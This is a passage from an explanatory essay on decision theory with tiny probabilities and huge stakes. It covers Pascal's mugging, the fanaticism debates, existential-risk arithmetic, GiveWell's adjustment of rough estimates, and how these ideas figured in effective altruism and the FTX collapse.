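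Yudkowsky found this "overly clever". He was uneasy about someone who hands over the money while still almost certain that it will do no good. If he saw the sky open, he would decide that his original probability had been a mistake. An ideal reasoner would never need to make that kind of correction, but people can't work out everything their beliefs imply and sometimes have to revise them. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay a mugger who only asked him to imagine the hole in the sky.

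The leverage penalty alone doesn't make the sums converge. A story about N lives with probability 1/N contributes one expected life, and there are infinitely many values of N. Yudkowsky therefore kept the complexity penalty too, which shrinks the contributions of more complicated stories so that the total stays finite. He called the combination his best current idea and the problem "wide-open".

He also complained that people had begun to use "Pascal's mugging" for any high-stakes appeal to donors, whether or not the odds were low. He thought the real puzzle arises only with numbers like a googolplex, which a simple complexity penalty can't offset.

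Hanson's argument gives a reason to lower the probability other than wanting to keep the five dollars. But it helps only when the probability is open to argument. Someone who knows the odds, as in a fair lottery, can't lower them and must still decide whether a big enough prize makes up for a tiny chance of winning.

### The devil's tickets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and each further swap again multiplies the prize by 10 and the chance of getting it by 0.999.

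| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each swap multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so it looks like an excellent deal. But someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features: it is reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, which others call fanatical, a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than any sure thing, however good. On a timid theory, at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in its probability. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. If a theory isn't timid,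 a large enough prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability. A finite number of slight drops leads from certainty to any chance above zero, so if the theory is also transitive, the long shot at the end is better than the sure thing at the start, and the theory is reckless.

This argument has the same form as Yudkowsky's chain from torture to dust specks, with probability in place of the severity of pain. If anything, it is harder to resist. Pain may have thresholds that nobody has yet described, but, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, probability has a well-understood scale with no natural boundary between high and low. So anyone who accepts the torture because each step of that chain makes things worse needs a good reason to refuse the devil's offers partway through. The leverage penalty isn't one, because the odds are given in the story.

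Refusing to follow the arithmetic leads to a difficulty. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, and a timid theory implies that no plan with a 9.9% chance of success is better, however many people it would save. Now suppose the plan is changed so that in 99 out of 100 cases where it would have saved 1,000 people it saves 10,000, and in the remaining case it saves 999. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who holds the theory must say that at least one of these changes was not an improvement, or give up transitivity.

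### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's reply

Most people reject fanaticism because it seems absurd. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) replies that our feelings about small probabilities are poor guides. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These are clear mistakes, and they weaken the intuition against fanaticism. They don't show that the intuition is false, since someone who wrongly ignores a 1% risk may still be right to ignore a risk of one in 10^100.

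Wilkinson also argues for fanaticism without assuming that people should maximise expected value. His main premise is stochastic dominance, which says that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Kosonen presents a simple version of the argument, here with illustrative numbers. One plan creates one happy life for certain, and a risky plan has a 1% chance of creating 101. A planet 500 light years away, which nobody on Earth can affect, has a 1% chance of containing no happy lives and a 0.99% chance of containing each number from 1 to 100. The risky plan happens to succeed exactly when the planet is empty. Adding the lives in both places gives these chances:

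| Total happy lives | With the safe plan | With the risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

The risky plan dominates because it differs from the safe plan only in moving a 0.01% chance from one life to 101. If the planet is irrelevant to what we should do on Earth, the risky plan must also be better without it. The same construction works for any probability, however small, so the two principles together imply fanaticism.

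Wilkinson uses the Indus Valley civilisation, whose history is still largely unknown, to answer anyone who accepts that uncertainty about distant places matters. If our uncertainty about how well its people lived is spread widely enough, the risky plan dominates when we include the value of their lives in the total. But opponents of fanaticism would prefer the safe plan, or at least not prefer the risky one, once they learned what had happened there, whatever it was. So they would have to choose the risky plan now, knowing that years of archaeology would certainly change their minds.

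Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that the general principles behind these arguments cause trouble for fanatics too. In his example, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. One gamble creates 2 happy lives if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. A worse gamble has the same odds but creates 1, 3, 7 and so on. If distant places are irrelevant, playing the better gamble both here and on another planet must be better than playing the worse one in both places. But Russell links the two worse gambles with an extra coin flip. It determines which of them creates a single life, and the other creates one less than twice the better gamble's number. Each still has a half chance of creating 1 life, a quarter chance of 3, an eighth chance of 7, and so on. Together, though, they always create exactly as many lives as two better gambles,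 so the pair can't be worse.

Wilkinson's complaint about changing one's mind also applies to fanatics. Suppose a fanatic holds a gamble that yields one more life at every flip than another gamble whose expected value is infinite. They prefer the gamble they hold by stochastic dominance. But it will yield a finite number of lives, and a fanatic would give up any finite number for a fresh try at the other gamble. Kosonen shows how to exploit this. A fanatic who expects to pay $100 for that swap later will pay $50 now to rule it out, although they could have kept their original gamble for free by declining every offer.

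A defender of fanaticism can limit the principles to gambles with finitely many outcomes, or to cases where events here and far away are independent, and Russell agrees that the restricted principles still support fanaticism. But the restrictions are hard to justify. It is hard to see why a distant planet should be irrelevant to ordinary gambles but relevant to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and a fanatic, who thinks prizes can grow without limit, can't easily dismiss those infinite gambles as meaningless. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

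### Ways of avoiding fanaticism

Someone who rejects fanaticism thinks that some sure good beats every prize at some tiny probability. Wilkinson considers what follows for smaller sure goods. If some smaller good loses to a large enough prize at that probability, then multiplying both payoffs by the same amount can reverse the preference, even though the probabilities are unchanged. If no smaller good loses, then even the most trivial sure benefit beats any prize at that probability. In that case, somewhere between that probability and certainty, there must be two almost equal probabilities where no prize at the lower one beats even a trivial benefit at the higher one.

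A bounded utility function, which puts a ceiling on the utility of any outcome, leads to the reversal. It solves the mugging because the offer can never be worth more than the ceiling times the probability that the mugger delivers. It also ensures that expected utilities always converge. Kosonen notes that standard axioms for expected utility typically require a bound, although the basic von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which covers gambles with finitely many outcomes, doesn't.

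But a ceiling on the value of lives conflicts with Yudkowsky's premise that every life adds the same amount. It also makes the value of rescuing people here depend on how many happy people live elsewhere, as it did for the logarithmic rescuer. Beckstead and Thomas add a case in which a fair coin gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is already close to the ceiling, it would be wrong to accept one extra second of misery on tails in return for 10^80 years of happy life on heads.

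Bounded utility can even encourage long shots. In a utopia with a long and happy recorded history, total value may already be so close to the upper limit that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It could then be better to take a gamble that helps only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory is true and the past was really terrible, because total value would be low enough in that case for their benefit to count. If the limit is very high, bounded utility may still recommend gambles that look fanatical.

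The philosopher Bradley Monton would instead ignore sufficiently small probabilities, an idea he traces to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The simplest version of this rule gives different answers depending on how finely one describes the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and the rule would ignore them all if they were listed separately. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring the best and worst extremes of the range of outcomes, except to break ties.

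Their repair still changes the ranking abruptly at the threshold, so a chance just below it of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. Kosonen, who has studied this approach at length, warns that alternatives to fanaticism can also be open to money pumps. Huemer's argument against ignoring tiny risks applies here too.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes a weaker standard, on which a person's choices are rational as long as they respect stochastic dominance. In Yudkowsky's rescue example, neither plan dominates when considered alone, since the sure plan is likelier to save at least 400 people and the gamble is likelier to save 500. But Tarsney showed that if people are uncertain enough about how much value there is in parts of the world their choice won't affect, the option with the higher expected utility comes to dominate, much as the risky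 plan did once the distant planet was included. This takes more uncertainty when the advantage rests on a tiny chance of a huge prize. People would therefore often have to follow the arithmetic in ordinary cases but could turn down many long shots. With enough uncertainty, however, even a fanatical gamble dominates, and Tarsney's view then requires people to take it.

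## How has the rule guided the choice of causes, and what limits were put on it?

Yudkowsky applied the arithmetic to charity before he had a slogan for it. In *One Life Against the World*, a post from May 2007, a philanthropist can spend $10 million seeking a cure for a spectacular disease that afflicts only a hundred people, or for a duller one that afflicts 100,000 people and kills 10% of them. The money is equally likely to produce either cure. The duller disease kills 10,000 people, so curing it saves at least a hundred times as many lives.

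Yudkowsky rejects the objection that a single life already has unimaginable value, so saving more adds little. He imagines a man who drags one deaf child off a railway line and then calmly sips a Diet Pepsi as the train bears down on another, because he is already "unimaginably" far ahead on points. Yudkowsky concludes that "we have a duty to maximize, not satisfice" (to satisfice is to settle for good enough). He adds that anyone who knowingly saves one life when they could have saved two is as damned as a murderer. The comparison between the diseases doesn't require so severe a judgment, since one can think the philanthropist who picks the rare disease is generous but mistaken.

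### From mosquito nets to the far future

The choice in *Feeling Moral* between a $700,000 marrow transplant and mosquito nets for some 200 children works the same way. By 2022 the charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a life with nets at about $5,500, rather than the $3,500 the example implies. At that price the money would save about 127 children, and even if that estimate were a hundred times too high, the nets would still be the better choice.

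Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good, relies on comparisons like this one. The resemblance alone doesn't show that its members learned to make them from Yudkowsky.

Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, involves far larger numbers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the future could hold 10^54 years of human life, or 10^52 lives of a hundred years each, if people learn to travel between the stars and to emulate human brains on computers. If this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, the expected number is still 10^50 lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point (10^-20) is then worth 10^30 lives. Bostrom put the value at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, which is ten billion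 times less than his figures imply. Either number is far larger than the good a donor could do for people alive today.

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews objected that nobody can measure such tiny changes in risk. Suppose someone gives $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded to work on AI risk. If the gift lowers the chance of extinction by 10^-17, it saves 10^35 lives on average, but if it lowers the chance by only 10^-65, it saves a ten-trillionth of a life.

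One reply was that 10^-65 is too low to be a serious guess. It is a millionth of the rough chance, about 10^-59, that someone wins the lottery twice in a row and is immediately afterwards hit by a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb in the same second. The worry remains even with a more realistic probability, because a donation might also raise the risk, for example by drawing attention to a dangerous technology. If nobody can say whether the donation is more likely to help or to harm, multiplying by 10^52 doesn't tell the donor what to do.

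In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection, that calculations like Bostrom's often treat a cut in risk as if it lasted for the whole future and ignore the danger that remains. If humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive nine centuries (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ and so on). Removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to ten. With any other constant risk r, the expected number rises from (1 − r)/r to 1/r, so the gain is still exactly one century.

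The expected values become enormous again if the danger is temporary. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, each percentage point of risk removed now would be worth 10,000 centuries. So a donor who relies on Bostrom's figures has to believe that the risk will almost vanish once people survive the current danger.

People who accept the arithmetic can still disagree about which causes to support. In a January 2014 conversation about existential risk with Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky called the size of the future population "complete guesswork and speculation" but accepted a vast number for the sake of argument. He still saw little reason to separate disasters that could kill everyone from those that would only wreck civilisation, since a wrecked civilisation might never recover. Yudkowsky replied that a 90% chance of losing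 the galaxies is 90 times as bad as a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the calculation but doubted that anyone could estimate the chances so precisely.

### High stakes without low odds

Yudkowsky's case for working on AI risk doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, from March 2009, he complains that people invoke Pascal's wager whenever someone mentions a large payoff. He says Pascal's argument failed because Pascal's God was improbable and had possible rivals, not because the reward was large. His examples are cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them) and the possibility that physics allows an infinite future.

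In a 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that advocates of work on existential risk should not argue from low probabilities of large impact, because some projects have at least a medium chance of helping and make better use of the money. He also thought it bad reasoning to say that a probability can be as small as you like, because the conclusion then no longer depends on the facts.

By 2025 Yudkowsky thought disaster was almost certain if AI development continued on its present course. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Others who work on AI safety tend to be less sure. One writer who asked them how likely extinction was within ten years heard answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%.

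With risks this large, the case for acting doesn't depend on counting future generations. About 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 of them on average. A project that did this for $44 million would match mosquito nets at $5,500 a life. But a donor also needs to know how likely the project is to lower the risk by that much, and a high probability of doom doesn't show that. It also doesn't support counting Bostrom's 10^52 future lives, because if many dangers lie ahead, those people are unlikely ever to exist, even if one danger shrinks a little.

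Critics also ask where the probabilities come from. Astronomers have a record of asteroid impacts, but there is no record of past superintelligences. *Error-Adjusted Expected Value* (2011), a post on a philosophy blog, argues that a rough personal estimate of the chance that some futuristic technology will destroy the world should count for less than a well-established probability. Researchers also disagree about methods. In the exchange that *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* covers, Seth Baum argued that rigour trades off against ease of use. His opponents agreed but thought the field could easily improve on both. These are good reasons to distrust an estimate of 99%, but a more cautious 10% or 20% would still be alarming.

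### Estimates that are too good to be true

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky expresses the distrust of rough estimates mathematically. He starts by comparing two restaurants, and says one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones, at the site's average score of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. By that formula, the restaurant with three reviews would score 3.97 and the one with 200 would score 4.70.

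Karnofsky treats charities in the same way. The prior is a donor's idea, before seeing an estimate, of how much good such actions usually do. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a charity's value is estimated at 10. If the estimate's error also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation s, combining the two gives a best guess of 10/(1 + s²). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the general formula.

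| Standard deviation of the error | What an estimate of 10 is worth |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

Karnofsky applies this to Pascal's mugging by assuming that wilder claims have larger errors. If an estimate of X has an error of X, its adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which peaks at 0.5 when X is 1. Beyond that, bigger promises make the mugger's offer worth less, with the value falling to about 0.1 when X is 10 and 0.01 when X is 100.

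In 2010 William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism then known as Will Crouch, relied on such an error when he recommended a charity that treats children for parasitic worms. He used a published estimate that deworming cost $3.40 for each year of healthy life gained. To be cautious, he assumed that the quarter of the charity's budget spent on other things achieved nothing, which raised the estimated cost only to $4.60. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports major problems in the source of the $3.40 figure. Correcting them raised the estimated cost of deworming about a hundredfold.

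Choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to select one whose value has been overestimated, a problem the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose three charities are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, and the highest of a hundred would be about 2.5. Each estimate is unbiased, but a donor who picks the highest should expect to be disappointed. Giving up explicit numbers doesn't avoid the problem, because informal comparisons also involve uncertainty and a search for the best option, as Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out.

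In 2013 MIRI paid for a reply to Karnofsky. It accepted that noisy estimates need adjusting, but argued that his bell curve rules out extraordinary charities in advance. The curve is about 10^22 times lower at ten standard deviations above the mean than at the mean. Yet vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. If very good charities are less rare than the curve implies, one that does 100 times as much good might be only 1,000 times harder to find, and research can sometimes identify one charity in a thousand. The reply also warned that if an estimate already allows for how rarely charities do great good, a donor who lowers it again will undervalue the charity.

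Karnofsky answered that he had never meant to rule out work on existential risk. He said that a vast possible benefit neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one. He objected to charities that offered no strong argument beyond the size of the stakes. He added that ordinary aid may also have a small chance of enormous effects, since people who receive help can go on to help others. He had described himself in 2011 as risk-neutral in his giving, so he accepted the multiplication but disputed the numbers people put into it. The remaining disagreement was largely about whether MIRI had made a strong enough case for its work.

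GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes further and suggests that people should be slower to act on a probability when the reasoning behind it is shaky, even after they have adjusted the number. This departs from the rule, which treats every 50% chance alike.

Rough estimates can still be enough to rank two causes when the gap between them is wide. Training a guide dog costs about $50,000, while $50 may restore the sight of someone with trachoma, an eye infection, so the estimates would have to be wrong a thousandfold to reverse the ranking. The philosopher Leif Wenar attacked GiveWell in *Wired* for publishing figures alongside phrases such as "very rough guess". Defenders of GiveWell reply that a number is only a best estimate, which donors should weigh along with everything else they know. That is reasonable, but people often repeat the $5,500 figure without a range, so readers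 can't tell whether $2,000 or $9,000 would surprise GiveWell.

### Rules for people who make mistakes

In October 2008, nine months after "Circular Altruism", Yudkowsky argued that people should not do certain things even when a calculation favours them. "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)" argues that people evolved to believe they should take power for everyone's good, and then to use it for their own. He therefore proposes a rule against cheating to gain power, even when cheating would benefit the group. He says that killing one innocent person to save five might be right for a mind without this corruption, but he won't give that answer for himself, because no human can be as certain of the facts as the question requires.

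"Ethical Injunctions", from the same month, adds that people who find a convincing argument for breaking such a rule are more likely to have fooled themselves than to have found a real exception. As a made-up example, suppose that breaking the rule is best in one case in 1,000, and that people always recognise those cases but also wrongly see an exception in one in 50 of the others. When they conclude that they should break the rule, they are then right only about 5% of the time.

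Putting that 5% back into the calculation isn't enough, because a large enough imagined benefit would outweigh it. The injunction works only if people keep to it without recalculating in each case. Yudkowsky can defend this by its results, since people who follow the injunction may do more good than people who look for exceptions. But it means he wants people to multiply only when choosing between honest ways of helping, even if the arithmetic favors cheating.

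Yudkowsky's April 2009 post "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately" softens the demand to maximise. In 2007 he had compared people who knowingly save fewer lives than they could to murderers, but here he tells donors to set some money aside for "fuzzies", or warm feelings, and to buy "utilons", or units of good done, separately. He advises a new billionaire who wants fuzzies to give $10,000 to a struggling woman who is about to drop out of college, and to look separately for the charity with the highest expected value per dollar. He argues that trying to buy both with one gift gets less of each. An advice column in Vox later cited the idea when discussing whether to help homeless people nearby.

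Karnofsky warned more broadly in September 2022, in a post arguing that effective altruism is about maximising and that maximising is perilous. He wrote that people who maximise one thing are liable to sacrifice everything else, and that effective altruists don't agree on what they are maximising. He thought most of them avoided the danger by tempering the idea with ordinary decency and moderation.

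### Double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, took the arithmetic further than most. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, introduced him on its podcast as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruism and to projects for the long-term future. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, a Conversations with Tyler interview published in March 2022, that he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare.

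Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths wouldn't interact, because otherwise people from one might have settled the other anyway. He never plainly said yes, but he accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that this would gamble the world into nonexistence, he said it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

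| Rounds | Expected number of Earths | Chance that anything is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% |
| 100 | 7.24 | about 6 in 10^30 |

In Cowen's game, each round stakes everything won so far. If every life adds the same value, each further round is worth playing, so a player who follows the rule never stops and is certain to lose everything. Repeating Yudkowsky's rescue gambles is different, because a failure in one leaves the people saved in the others alive.

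Gamblers who want their money to grow over the long run often use the Kelly criterion, under which they would stake only 2% of it on an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning. This maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, but Yudkowsky rejects valuing lives logarithmically. On his assumptions about lives, he therefore can't easily refuse even the first round. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin criticises Bankman-Fried's attitude to such bets but doesn't want people to stop taking calculated risks or using probabilities because of it.

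FTX collapsed in November 2022 amid reports that Bankman-Fried had diverted billions of dollars of customers' money. He later received a 25-year federal prison sentence for defrauding them, as Confino (2024) reports in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*. Some observers blamed ideas common in effective altruism, according to Common Dreams' *Has the FTX Debacle Discredited Effective Altruism?* (2022), which defends the movement.

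The interview is weak evidence for that explanation, because in it he was answering a puzzle with known odds, not explaining why he took customers' money. Plenty of people commit fraud without any theory of expected value. Anyone who tried to justify a fraud by multiplying would also have to count the harm to the customers and to every cause the money supported, and Cowen's game leaves out both.

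Effective altruists disagreed about the lesson. In *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), MacAskill wrote that clear-thinking members of the movement should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning, and linked to Karnofsky's warning. The Common Dreams article says that the end sometimes does justify the means. *FTX FAQ*, a guide on the movement's online forum, notes that several people had pointed to Yudkowsky's 2008 rule against cheating to seize power.

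On 12 November 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that people who had already done the work FTX's grants paid for shouldn't feel morally obliged to return the money. A few days later, in *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing*, he imagined the fantasy novelist Naomi Novik planning to give some of her royalties to FTX's customers. He wrote that a friend might gently explain to her that the fraud wasn't mostly about her, even if Bankman-Fried had presented himself as a fan of her books. The comparison is lenient toward effective altruists, since Novik's novels don't tell readers how to weigh risks to millions of people, but Yudkowsky had published his rule against cheating 14 years before FTX collapsed.
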